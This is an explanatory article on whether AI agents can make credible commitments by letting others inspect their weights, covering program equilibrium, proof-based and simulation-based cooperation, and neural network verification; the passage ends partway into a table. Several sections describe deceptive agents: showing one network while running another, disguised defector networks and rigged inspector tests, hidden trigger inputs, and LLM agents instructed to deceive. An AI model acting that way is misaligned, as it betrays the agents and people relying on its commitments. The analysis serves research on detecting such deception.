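# Can AI agents make credible commitments by letting others inspect their neural network weights?

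## What is a credible commitment, and what would weights have to show?

A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have good reason to believe its maker will carry out, even if breaking it would later benefit them. People make commitments credible by signing contracts or by having a reputation to lose. AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals with some independence, might also be able to do this by letting others inspect how they work inside, in a way people can't. Advanced agents run on neural networks, and a trained neural network is essentially a file of numbers called weights. One agent could give this file to another, which could then check what the network would do. Whether such a check could give two AI agents grounds to rely on each other is a question of both game theory and computer security.

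### Binding oneself

The modern idea of commitment owes much to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) described the tactic as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". A buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. Saying he won't go higher doesn't help, because the seller knows he would. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, then paying $17,000 would cost him $22,000. That is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

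The bet works only if the seller can see it and nobody can cancel it. Cancelling it is easier than it looks because, as Schelling noted, the seller can find the third party and offer them a modest sum to release the buyer.

Schelling describes a promise as a commitment to the other party in a bargain. People need one whenever an agreement leaves any incentive to cheat, but sometimes they have no way to make one. A kidnapper who has lost his nerve would like to let his prisoner go, and the prisoner would gladly swear never to inform on him. Both want that oath to be binding, but they may find no way to make it so.

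Clifton's (2020) research agenda on preventing conflict between advanced AI systems, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, treats an agent's commitment as credible if another agent has reason to believe it will do what it says. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines the term slightly differently, calling a commitment credible when other actors believe in it. The difference matters here because a good liar can also be believed, so an agent deciding whether to rely on a stranger needs reasons to believe the stranger.

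Clifton's example of a commitment without credibility is a threat. Once the target has refused the threatener's demand, carrying out the threat would only leave the threatener worse off, because the target has already chosen. A target that foresees this will refuse. A threatener that could bind itself beforehand to carry out the threat would get its way more often. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* therefore calls the ability to commit "dual-use", since it supports extortion as well as treaties and trade.

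### A promise in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Promises have the same problem as threats, and the usual model is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table shows the payoffs for one player, and the other player faces the same payoffs.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
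| **Defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

T is the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for being exploited. Any numbers with T > R > P > S make a Prisoner's Dilemma. The numbers here also satisfy a condition that Clifton includes, 2R > T + S (6 > 5), so the players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. Clifton calls T − R, the gain from defecting on a cooperator, "greed" (2 here), and P − S, the gain from defecting on a defector, "fear" (1 here). Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Each player then gets 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a common view that the puzzle shows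 a conflict between individual and group rationality.

Now suppose one player announces before the round that it will cooperate. The announcement doesn't change any of the four payoffs. If the listener believes the promise with probability q, it gets 3q on average by cooperating and 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, by defecting. Defecting is always better, by 1 + q, so the more firmly the listener believes the promise, the more it expects to gain by defecting. The speaker also still does better by defecting, and the listener can work that out.

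A binding promise helps if it is a promise to cooperate if the other player does and to defect if it doesn't. The other player then chooses between 3 and 1, and cooperates. If the promise were to cooperate unconditionally, the other player would defect, taking 5 and leaving 0. Schelling analyzed a game of this form and found that when the players move in turn, only one of them needs to be able to bind itself, because the other can then safely go first. When they move at the same time, both need enforceable promises. An agent moving simultaneously also can't make its choice depend on an act it can't yet see, so it has to rely on something visible beforehand. The other agent's program is an obvious candidate, and the theory of program equilibrium starts from there.

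All of this concerns a single round. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same four payoffs with language-model agents, who play ten rounds without knowing when play will end. Their messages are also non-binding, but an agent that breaks its word can get a lower payoff in the next round as a result.

The familiar remedies change the payoffs from outside. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow payments, assurance contracts and legal contracts as devices that AI agents could use, either in their human versions or in versions of their own. Suppose each player deposits 3 points with a third party, who keeps the deposit of anyone who defects. Defecting on a cooperator now brings 2 instead of 5, and mutual defection brings −2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Any deposit above 2 would work. But the players need a third party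 that they both trust and that can tell when someone has defected.

Letting others inspect an agent is a different kind of remedy, because it leaves the payoffs unchanged and gives the other player evidence about what the agent will choose. Schelling gives a similar example, in which someone who wants to prove his income can open his books, provided that a reputable firm has audited them.

### What is in the file

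A neural network consists of a very large number of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. With weights of 2 and −3, inputs of 1 and 0.5 give a sum of 2 × 1 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.5. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good by some measure. The weights then stay fixed unless someone trains the network further. The weights and the architecture, which is the plan of how the units connect, together determine how the network turns inputs into outputs.

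A run of the network passes one input through all the layers once. In a language model, the input is a stretch of text, and the output is a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Ordinary software then picks a word or fragment, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A short paragraph takes about a hundred runs.

An agent has more parts than its neural network. It receives instructions, which enter the network as part of the input. It usually has a memory of earlier events, and tools such as a web browser or access to a bank account. Other software controls when the network runs and what happens to its output. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) describes agentic systems as containing one or more reasoning modules that can call tools, retrieve data, update memory and delegate work to other agents.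 Those agents may have different tools and a different memory. Two agents with the same weights can therefore differ in how trustworthy they are, if their instructions differ or if the surrounding software acts on some outputs and drops others.

Still, anyone who has an agent's weights and architecture can make an exact copy of the network and run it as often as the hardware permits, which is impossible with a human negotiator. Each run starts from the same state, so the copy doesn't remember earlier questions, as a person would, and can't use them to guess what the next one is for. An inspecting agent can change one word of the input and compare the results, or stage a chance to cheat that looks just like the real one. It can also record every intermediate number the network computes.

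That much access does not amount to understanding. In 2020 Anni Leskelä surveyed possible commitment mechanisms for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems. *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* observes that no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, and that after years of effort we still mostly don't understand even the wiring diagram of the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. The worm comparison is slightly unfair, because anyone with a network's weights can run it, while the wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not how strongly each one acts on the next, which isn't enough to simulate the worm. But running a network only shows what it does on the inputs someone thought to try, and doesn't by itself explain why it does it or what it would do on other inputs. How much more an AI could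 learn by reading the weights directly is disputed.

### Behaviour, identity and persistence

Suppose two AI agents run the pumps for two irrigation districts, one on the east bank of a reservoir and one on the west. Tonight is the last chance to draw water before the dry season. If both agents take half, each district gets a payoff of 3. If one agent drains the reservoir while the other keeps to half, the first agent's district gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both pump as fast as they can, they spoil much of the water and each district gets 1. The eastern agent promises to take only half if the western agent commits to the same, and it shows its weights as proof of good faith. The western agent copies the weights and tests the copy in several thousand simulations of the coming night. In every simulation where the western agent has made that commitment, the copy takes half.

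The western agent now has good evidence about a file, but the promise can still fail on *behaviour*, meaning that the network itself would not keep it. For example, the network might drain the reservoir at one particular water gauge reading that the western agent never tried. The western district would run dry whether somebody planted that exception or it arose by accident in training without anyone knowing.

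Even if the network in the file would keep the promise on every possible input, it may not be the network that works the pumps. This is the problem of *identity*. The eastern agent could show this file and run a different one. It could also run the file it showed, but under other instructions or behind software that overrides the output. Clifton describes a simple case in which two robots play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons and can read each other's source code. Unless each can also verify that the output of the other robot's code controls its button press, the code and the physical act may not match. Clifton calls this a "credibility gap".

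*Persistence* is about whether anything will replace or bypass the network before the promise falls due. The right network may be in charge at noon, but by midnight the eastern agent may have retrained it, replaced it or set up a second agent with its own pump. The agent may also have arranged a bypass before the inspection. Leskelä points out that even if an agent has rebuilt itself to be easy to read, it would take a lot of resources to make sure that it hasn't already secretly changed something relevant in its environment. For example, it could have fitted a timer to one of the reservoir's sluice gates last week. The water would then run out even though the network did exactly what was promised. Schelling's house buyer had a related weakness, since his bet bound him only as long as nobody bought him out of it.

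Evidence on one of these points does little to establish the others. A mathematical proof that the network would share the water doesn't help the western district if another network controls the pumps. Sealing the machine room so that nobody can tamper with the network inside doesn't help either if that network was always going to drain the reservoir.

### From source code to opaque networks

The question is older than today's AI. In *trade or merge?*, a 2008 mailing-list message, Dai compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two corporations. Corporations can trade, which requires bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, which brings the cost of keeping managers in line. Dai suspected that merging might be a much more attractive option for AIs. In 2009, Dai and others discussed the subject again online. Many of them assumed that AIs could learn each other's source code and condition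 their choices on it. Dai proposed instead that two AIs build a new one together, each watching the construction. The assumption of known source code also met the objection that an agent can send fake code, which raises doubt about identity, or whether the code shown is the code the agent runs.

When Clifton's agenda appeared in January 2020, game theorists already had a small formal literature on players who can read each other's programs. Clifton presents such program-reading as an idealised form of mutual auditing, and says the credibility of an agent's commitments probably depends on how interpretable the agent is to others. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) mentions later experiments in which language-model agents played these "open-source games" and showed both cooperation and deception.

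In a survey, Leskelä considered what would remain of the idea of commitment through inspection if agents could not read one another. According to Leskelä, early discussions in AI safety often assumed that advanced AI would be built on a worked-out theory of intelligence, which might make its designs elegant enough for another AI to read. Progress had since come mostly from training in ever larger and more complex environments. The resulting systems could be as "hacky and opaque" as human brains, and perhaps harder for one another to read than people are, since people share an evolutionary history. Leskelä allowed that capable agents might one day rebuild themselves in a more transparent form if doing so enabled enough trade. For the meantime, Leskelä examined substitutes, including a far more powerful arbitrator that inspects every agent, chains of agents that already trust each other, and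 simple automatic devices that anyone can check, and found potentially serious drawbacks in all of them.

An agent that had only another agent's weights would need post-hoc interpretability, which means working out what a network represents and computes after training has finished. Leskelä thought such methods might be useful but would probably be laborious, and left them out of the survey.

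## What could agents agree on if they could read each other?

For more than twenty years, game theorists have studied agents that can read each other's decision procedures completely before they act, the way a programmer reads a short program. They found that the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma has cooperative solutions when both agents can do this. Neural networks are far harder to read than short programs, so these results show roughly the most that inspecting weights could achieve.

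### Cooperating with an exact copy

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of program equilibrium in 2004. Instead of choosing an action, each player submits a program. The program receives the text of the other player's program as input and returns an action, cooperate or defect. If player 1 submits program A and player 2 submits program B, then A runs on the text of B, B runs on the text of A, and the two actions determine the payoffs U₁(A, B) and U₂(A, B). A pair of programs (A\*, B\*) is a program equilibrium if

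U₁(A\*, B\*) ≥ U₁(A, B\*) for every program A, and

U₂(A\*, B\*) ≥ U₂(A\*, B) for every program B.

Neither player gains by submitting a different program, so this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a game in which the choices are programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses "program" broadly, for any commitment device that others can inspect, such as software, model weights or company bylaws.

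Tennenholtz's best-known program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both cooperate and each gets 3. If one player then switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the opponent defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium. Unlike in the ordinary dilemma, where the other player's choice stays fixed, switching programs here also changes what the opponent does.

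Readable programs make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium. No program earns more than 1 against one that ignores its input and always defects.

They also make many other deals possible, including lopsided ones. Suppose both players submit the same program, which defects unless the two texts match. If they match, player 1 cooperates and player 2 tosses a fair coin to decide whether to cooperate. Player 1 then averages 1.5 and player 2 averages 4. This is a poor deal for player 1, but it has no reason to switch because any other program would bring it at most 1. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* gives the general result that programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that leave each player at least what it could secure on its own, which is 1 in this game. Two agents that could read each other perfectly would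 still have to bargain over which deal to make.

An extra blank line is enough to break text matching. Two programs that behave identically but were written independently would defect against each other. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, points out that such programs compare source code without analysing it, so any rewrite defeats them. Analysis turned out to be hard too. Glass recalls an open tournament in 2013 in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code, and the top three finishers ignored it and played randomly.

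### Cooperating on proof

A sturdier program would check what the other program does, however it is written. FairBot, which Mihály Bárász and colleagues described in 2014, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if there is none. The proofs are written in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can express statements about programs by encoding the programs as numbers. As long as the system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

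It's much less clear what happens when FairBot meets a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Mutual cooperation looks consistent, but so does mutual defection, where neither finds a proof. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that the two copies cooperate.

Let C be the statement "FairBot cooperates with its copy", and write □X for "X has a proof". FairBot's code implies □C → C, because if there is a proof of C, FairBot finds it and cooperates. The formal system can prove this implication from the code. Let L be a sentence that amounts to "if L has a proof, then C". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such self-referring sentences. The argument then goes as follows.

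1. Suppose L has a proof. Then the system proves what L amounts to, □L → C. It can also check the proof of L, which gives it a proof of □L. Putting the two together gives a proof of C. So □L → □C, and the system can prove this implication by the reasoning just given.
2. The code gives □C → C. Chaining the two implications gives □L → C.
3. But □L → C is exactly what L amounts to, so the system has now proved L.
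4. Since L has a proof, the system can check that proof and establish □L.
5. Steps 2 and 4 together give C.

So a proof of C exists, both copies find it, and both cooperate. This argument can't be used to prove arbitrary statements, because it works only when the system can prove □C → C. The system can't prove the equivalent for most statements, since it can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. It can do so for FairBot's cooperation because a proof that FairBot cooperates causes FairBot to cooperate.

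FairBot as described can't be run, because against a defector it would search forever. Andrew Critch therefore proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches of limited length, and in 2022 he and two colleagues used it to analyse DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot considers only proofs within a budget of k symbols. The bounded theorem applies when the system can prove that, for all budgets above some point, a statement is true if it has a proof within the budget. The statement then has a proof within the budget for every large enough k.

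The proof fits because its length grows much more slowly than the budget. Most of the argument stays the same whatever k is, and writing down k takes only as many symbols as k has digits. The system also has to check proofs inside itself, which adds length. Critch assumed that this cost grows in proportion to the length of the proof being checked. Duclaux and colleagues dropped that assumption and showed, for one concrete proof system, that a polynomial of degree 16 is enough. They verified their results with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines.

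Two DupocBots with large enough budgets therefore cooperate, and the pair is a program equilibrium. A player who switches to another program can't defect against DupocBot while DupocBot cooperates, so that player can't earn more than 3. Unlike text matching, this works even when the other program is written quite differently. But nobody has computed how large k must be, and the search, though finite, is far too long to run in practice. Duclaux and colleagues established what DupocBot does by proving theorems about it, without running it.

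DupocBot may also fail to recognize some programs that would cooperate with it. One program in their collection searches for a proof that its opponent is a particular other program, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot that search always fails, so the program always cooperates. To verify this, DupocBot would need a proof, no more than k symbols long, that a search of length k fails. Whether a proof that short exists is an open problem in logic.

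It also matters a lot whether an agent needs proof to cooperate or proof to defect. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") sounds more trusting than DupocBot, and its code is DupocBot's with the two actions swapped everywhere. Duclaux and colleagues used this symmetry to work out what happens when the two meet. The proof system treats both actions alike, so the programs must act oppositely. Since nobody can exploit DupocBot, it defects and CupodBot cooperates, which gives CupodBot 0 at the payoffs used here. More surprisingly, two CupodBots with large budgets defect against each other. The proof is the same as the one showing that two DupocBots cooperate, with the actions swapped.

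### Simulating the other program

An agent could also run the other program to see what it does. The naive rule, "simulate the other program's response to me, then do the same", never finishes when two copies meet, because each simulation starts another. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a small change that fixes this. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result.

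When two copies meet, they still produce a chain of nested simulations, but each run has a chance ε of being the last. With ε = 0.05, the chain is 20 runs long on average, and the chance that it goes beyond 100 runs is about 0.6%. The probability that it never stops is zero. The last run returns "cooperate" and each run above it copies that answer, so both players cooperate.

A program that always defects will exploit this one with probability ε. At ε = 0.05 the defector averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, well below the 3 it could have had by cooperating. With these payoffs, a program that cooperates only some of the time does no better than 3 either, provided ε is at most one third, so two copies are in equilibrium. The method needs no theorem prover, and it responds the same way to any two programs that behave the same, even if their code is different.

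### From programs to weights

Text matching carries over to weights, since two agents can compare their weight files. This could help copies of one model recognise each other, though copies can still have different instructions and tools. It's useless for agents from different developers. Even networks that behave identically can have different files, because reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the file but not the output, and a layer of only ten units has 3,628,800 orderings.

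Proof carries over to neural networks in principle, but proving anything about a large network's behaviour is hard. Simulation looks like the best fit, because anyone who has the weights can run the network. But the simulated network has to respond to the agent simulating it, so it needs some way to take in that agent's weights. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* calls this practically intractable, because a network has too many weights to feed into another network, and it isn't clear how the second network would interpret them even if they fit. An agent with access to a computer could get around the size problem by running the other network as a tool. In Oesterheld's scheme, however, that network would need the same ability, and a large model would have to deliberate in full in each of the 20 or so nested runs.

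Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, sidestep the problem of reading and ask what would happen if agents' behaviour did respond to each other's parameters. In their simplest model, each player i chooses a single number θᵢ between −5 and 5, standing in for a network's weights. Player 1 cooperates with probability

p₁ = σ(θ₁ + γθ₂),

where σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability, and player 2's formula is the same with the numbers swapped. The coupling γ is how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. With γ = 0 the players are closed to each other, and this is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players learn selfishly, by repeatedly nudging their own number in whichever direction increases their own expected payoff.

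Start both numbers at 0, so that each player cooperates half the time. If player 1 raises θ₁ a little, two things happen.

- Its own probability of cooperating rises, at a rate of 1/4 (the slope of σ at 0). Against an opponent who cooperates half the time, this changes player 1's payoff at the rate (R + S − T − P)/2, which is −1.5 for the standard payoffs. Cooperating more costs it something.
- Player 2's probability of cooperating also rises, at a rate of γ/4. This changes player 1's payoff at the rate (R + T − S − P)/2, or 3.5.

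The total is ¼(−1.5 + 3.5γ). It is positive, so that selfish learning moves towards cooperation, if γ is greater than

γ\* = (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S) = 3/7 ≈ 0.43.

In simulations with 100 values of γ and 20 random starts for each, learning switched from defection to cooperation close to this value. A bigger temptation raises the threshold. If T were 1001 instead of 5, the threshold would be about 0.996, so each player would have to respond to the other's number almost as strongly as to its own.

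The threshold describes only which way learning moves from the midpoint, not whether the players will want to stay where they end up. Todorov and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.7, which is above 3/7. Suppose both players are at 5, which is almost full cooperation. If player 1 drops to −5, it cooperates only about 18% of the time, while player 2 still cooperates about 82% of the time. Player 1's payoff rises from 3 to about 3.9, so having both players at 5 isn't an equilibrium, although it is one with γ = 1.5.

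The reason it holds at 1.5 is a little suspicious, though, because player 1 can't really defect. The formula ties its behaviour so tightly to player 2's number that, with player 2 at 5, player 1 still cooperates 92% of the time even if it chooses −5. Unlike Tennenholtz's players, these players can't submit a program that ignores its input. An agent that could display the number 5 without having its behaviour tied to the other player's number would collect almost the full 5 points.

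In a further experiment, Todorov and colleagues added a small neural network to the formula and made the coupling learnable too. When the coupling started at 1.5, the players reached high joint payoffs. When they started with no sensitivity to either player's number, they did not reliably learn the coupling, even though the model could represent it. So agents may not learn conditional cooperation in training even when it is available and profitable.

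The model assumes that each agent's behaviour responds to the other's parameters, but does not explain how an agent would learn to understand them. It shows what agents could gain from that understanding, at least when each has one adjustable number.

### Seeing only part of the other agent

In practice, an agent that inspects another agent's weights would probably learn something about them without being able to tell for certain what the other agent will do. In 2023, Oesterheld and colleagues studied an extreme case, in which each agent sees only a single number for how similar the two agents are. An agent can then follow a rule like "cooperate if we are similar enough, otherwise defect". They proved that such rules can support the same cooperative outcomes as full transparency, and in their experiments simple machine-learning methods learned to cooperate.

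This is encouraging, since comparing two networks is much easier than understanding either. But the similarity score needs to change when the relevant behaviour does. Comparing the weight files directly would not ensure this, because an agent could change a tiny fraction of its weights to make itself defect on one occasion and still look very similar.

Duclaux and colleagues studied the range between no information and complete information about the opponent. They used eight programs: two that always do the same thing, four that simulate their opponent against various test programs, and two that search for proofs, DupocBot and CupodBot. Each program receives a probability distribution over which of the eight it is facing. It determines which of them it would cooperate with, and cooperates if their combined probability is at least α, the caution level (for example, 0.8).

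They measured transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is 3 bits, so a transparency of 0.48 removes 1.44 bits. The information was either behavioural, which makes programs hard to tell apart if they act alike against most opponents, or syntactic, which does so if their code has a similar structure. The researchers calculated all the equilibria for 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution. They also simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. The table shows how much transparency was needed for full cooperation to be an equilibrium. They used the payoffs T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1.

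| Caution (α) | Transparency needed, behavioural signals | Transparency needed, syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation becomes possible, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled endlessly. Agents that insist on certainty before cooperating need complete transparency.

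I wouldn't carry these particular numbers over to anything else.

The results depend on a library of eight programs that the researchers chose, and the results for two of the pairings assume an answer to the open problem about proof lengths mentioned above. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but without a single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues also proved, more generally, that partial information does not help if each player can always replace its program with another that looks exactly the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player prefers. The possible outcomes are then exactly those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Even if an agent learns a great deal about another by inspecting it, this does not make cooperation possible unless it rules out a look-alike that defects.

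### How often may a disguise succeed?

Most disguises will work some of the time, and a short calculation shows how often they can work before cooperation fails. In the example of the two agents that share a reservoir, suppose the western agent inspects the eastern agent's weights. An honest network always passes, while a network built to drain the reservoir but look honest passes with probability f. If the western agent detects the disguise, both agents defect.

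An honest eastern agent gets R. A disguised one gets T if it passes and P if it doesn't, so it averages fT + (1 − f)P. Disguise does not pay as long as

fT + (1 − f)P ≤ R, or f ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

For the standard payoffs the limit is (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so inspection can miss up to half of all disguised defectors and still deter them. If draining the reservoir were worth 1001 instead of 5, the limit would be 2/1000 = 0.002, and inspection could miss no more than one in 500. An inspection method that is adequate for small trades may therefore be useless for the most important agreements.

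False alarms lower the limit because they reduce the expected payoff from honesty. If honest networks pass with probability h, and a rejection again leads to mutual defection, the limit is h(R − P)/(T − P). With h = 0.8 and the standard payoffs, it is 0.4.

The rate f also has to be the pass rate of the best disguise the eastern agent can find, which may be far higher than the average. If the western agent is open to inspection too, the eastern agent can run a copy of the inspector on one disguised network after another and submit one that passes. If the inspector always gives the same verdict on the same file, this raises f to 1 as long as any disguise works. To prevent this, the inspector would need to keep something unpredictable, such as a random choice of tests. The calculation also covers only deterrence, which can't protect against a network that has a harmful exception by accident,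 because nobody weighed the payoffs.

### Language models as readers and writers of programs

An agent whose weights nobody can read might write a short program to act for it, so that the other agent only has to read the program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* recommends this approach, with language models as the readers. The approach requires that a short program can do the job and that the program shown is the one that runs.

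In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models read such programs. They asked models whether each of 239 human-written strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To make sure the models weren't just recognising names like "Tit for Tat", they also tested versions with the comments removed and every name in the code scrambled. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 87.6% of the original programs and 84.2% of the scrambled ones. Models did worse on programs that involve chance.

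These models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But the task was easier than judging a commitment, because the opponent was fixed and nobody had written the programs to fool a reader. The error rate of around 15% also counts cooperative programs that a model wrongly distrusted, so it isn't the same as f. If f were close to 15%, it would be acceptable at the standard payoffs but far too high at T = 1001.

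Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages, and the programs played a ten-round game in each. Between stages, each agent could study its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Another language model classified the strategies and found that the deceptive agents did write programs meant to mislead, but these agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents. The cooperative agents lost some payoff to exploitation, but not much.

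The programs used their opponent's code most in the first stage, and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler over time and settled on variants of Tit for Tat, which repeats the opponent's last move. That makes sense in a ten-round game, where a player can punish a defection in the next round, but it also makes the cooperation in these experiments weak evidence on whether reading code could support a promise in a single round. When the researchers used the payoffs to model evolution, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff-maximisers took over.

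Glass replaced code with short documents in plain English. A language model reads two of them and decides what the first would do to the second: share 60 units equally, or keep everything. Nine strategies played each other. Mirror, which shares with those that would share with it, did best, and the strategy that always keeps everything came last. The game favors sharing more than the Prisoner's Dilemma does, because a player gains about as much from receiving one share as it loses by giving five. Players also can't lie about their strategies, since the document itself determines the decision.

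Plain English avoids the brittleness of exact matching, since an agent can still recognise a cooperative strategy when it's paraphrased. But a language model sometimes misjudges a cooperative opponent, much as a proof-seeking program can fail to find a proof. Claude Opus 4.6 made the original decisions. When Glass had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judge the same 81 pairings, they agreed with it on 79 and 78 of them, respectively. The disagreements were all about borderline cases, such as whether a strategy counts as too generous towards defectors.

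The three models did agree that when Mirror meets Mirror, both share. Mirror's rule, "Share if the other would share with me", is consistent with both agents sharing and with both taking, so the answer depends on the disposition of the model that does the judging. Another model could read both documents correctly and still choose taking. For two DupocBots, by contrast, Löb's theorem guarantees cooperation.

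## Can it be proved what a neural network will do?

DupocBot cooperates when it finds a proof about another program, and the theory behind it assumes that the other program is short. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Joey Marcellino objected that the "source code" of a superintelligent agent will probably be a neural network, and doubted that proofs about it are computationally feasible. Someone guessed in reply that superintelligences might eventually stop being neural networks. For today's agents, the question belongs to the field of formal verification. Researchers there have proved statements about networks with more than a hundred million weights, but those statements are much narrower than a promise.

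### A small proof by hand

Formal verification starts with a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. The aim is to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the set. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual definition: for a network Φ, an input set X and a set S of unsafe outputs, the verifier has to show that

Φ(x) ∉ S for every x in X.

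Unlike testing, such a proof would cover even the water gauge reading that the western agent never tried.

Consider a network with one input and two units,

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

for x between 0 and 2. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is one of the most common functions in neural networks. It returns its input if the input is positive, and otherwise returns 0. Suppose a negative output would break an agreement, so the task is to prove that f(x) is never below 0.

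The method that needs the least computation finds a range for each unit's value and combines the ranges. With x between 0 and 2, the first unit gives a value between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the second unit gives a value between 0 and 1. The method then calculates that the difference lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range includes negative numbers, so the proof fails, even though the network never gives a negative output. The method ignores that both units receive the same x. An output of −1 would require x to be 0 for the first unit and 2 for the second.

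Splitting the inputs at x = 1, where the second unit switches on, solves the problem.

- For x from 0 to 1, the second unit gives 0, so f(x) = x, which lies between 0 and 1.
- For x from 1 to 2, both units pass on their inputs unchanged, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.

The output is never negative in either half, which completes the proof.

The split works because a ReLU network becomes a linear formula once it's clear which units are on and which are off. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Usually far fewer matter, and in the example the first unit needed no split because x is never negative. Good verifiers compute tighter ranges than the ones above, and split only where those ranges are still too loose to settle the answer.

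### The worst case

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that it is NP-complete to determine whether any input to a ReLU network produces a given kind of output. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network on it, but no known method can find an input that produces that kind of output, or show that none exists, in reasonable time for every network.

Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and a solution makes every condition true. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, the formula

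y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

gives 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 when all three are 0. A network can compute one such y for each of n conditions and add them up. The sum reaches n only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for verifying every network would also solve every puzzle of this kind quickly. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

This result covers the worst case, and networks produced by ordinary training may be much easier to verify. But a dishonest agent could build a puzzle into its network that only it knows how to solve, and defect on the input that solves it. It could also make verification harder without changing the network's behaviour, as a tool called Relusplitter already does. The inspecting agent's best defence is probably to refuse any network that it can't verify in the time available, which gives honest agents a reason to choose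 networks that are easy to verify.

Katz and colleagues also built a verifier. Earlier tools could handle only very small networks, with 10 to 20 units in a single hidden layer. Theirs worked on 45 networks of 300 units each, prototypes for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and scores five possible manoeuvres. For 41 of the networks, the verifier proved a property of the "clear of conflict" score that applies when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. These proofs took an average of 2.7 hours each, and the verifier ran out of time on the other four networks. Another proof took 50 hours.

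### What the tools can do now

Verification has become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, often needed about two seconds. Its results on some of the other problems show that performance depends heavily on the type of network and the property being verified.

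| Networks | Weights | Property to prove | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
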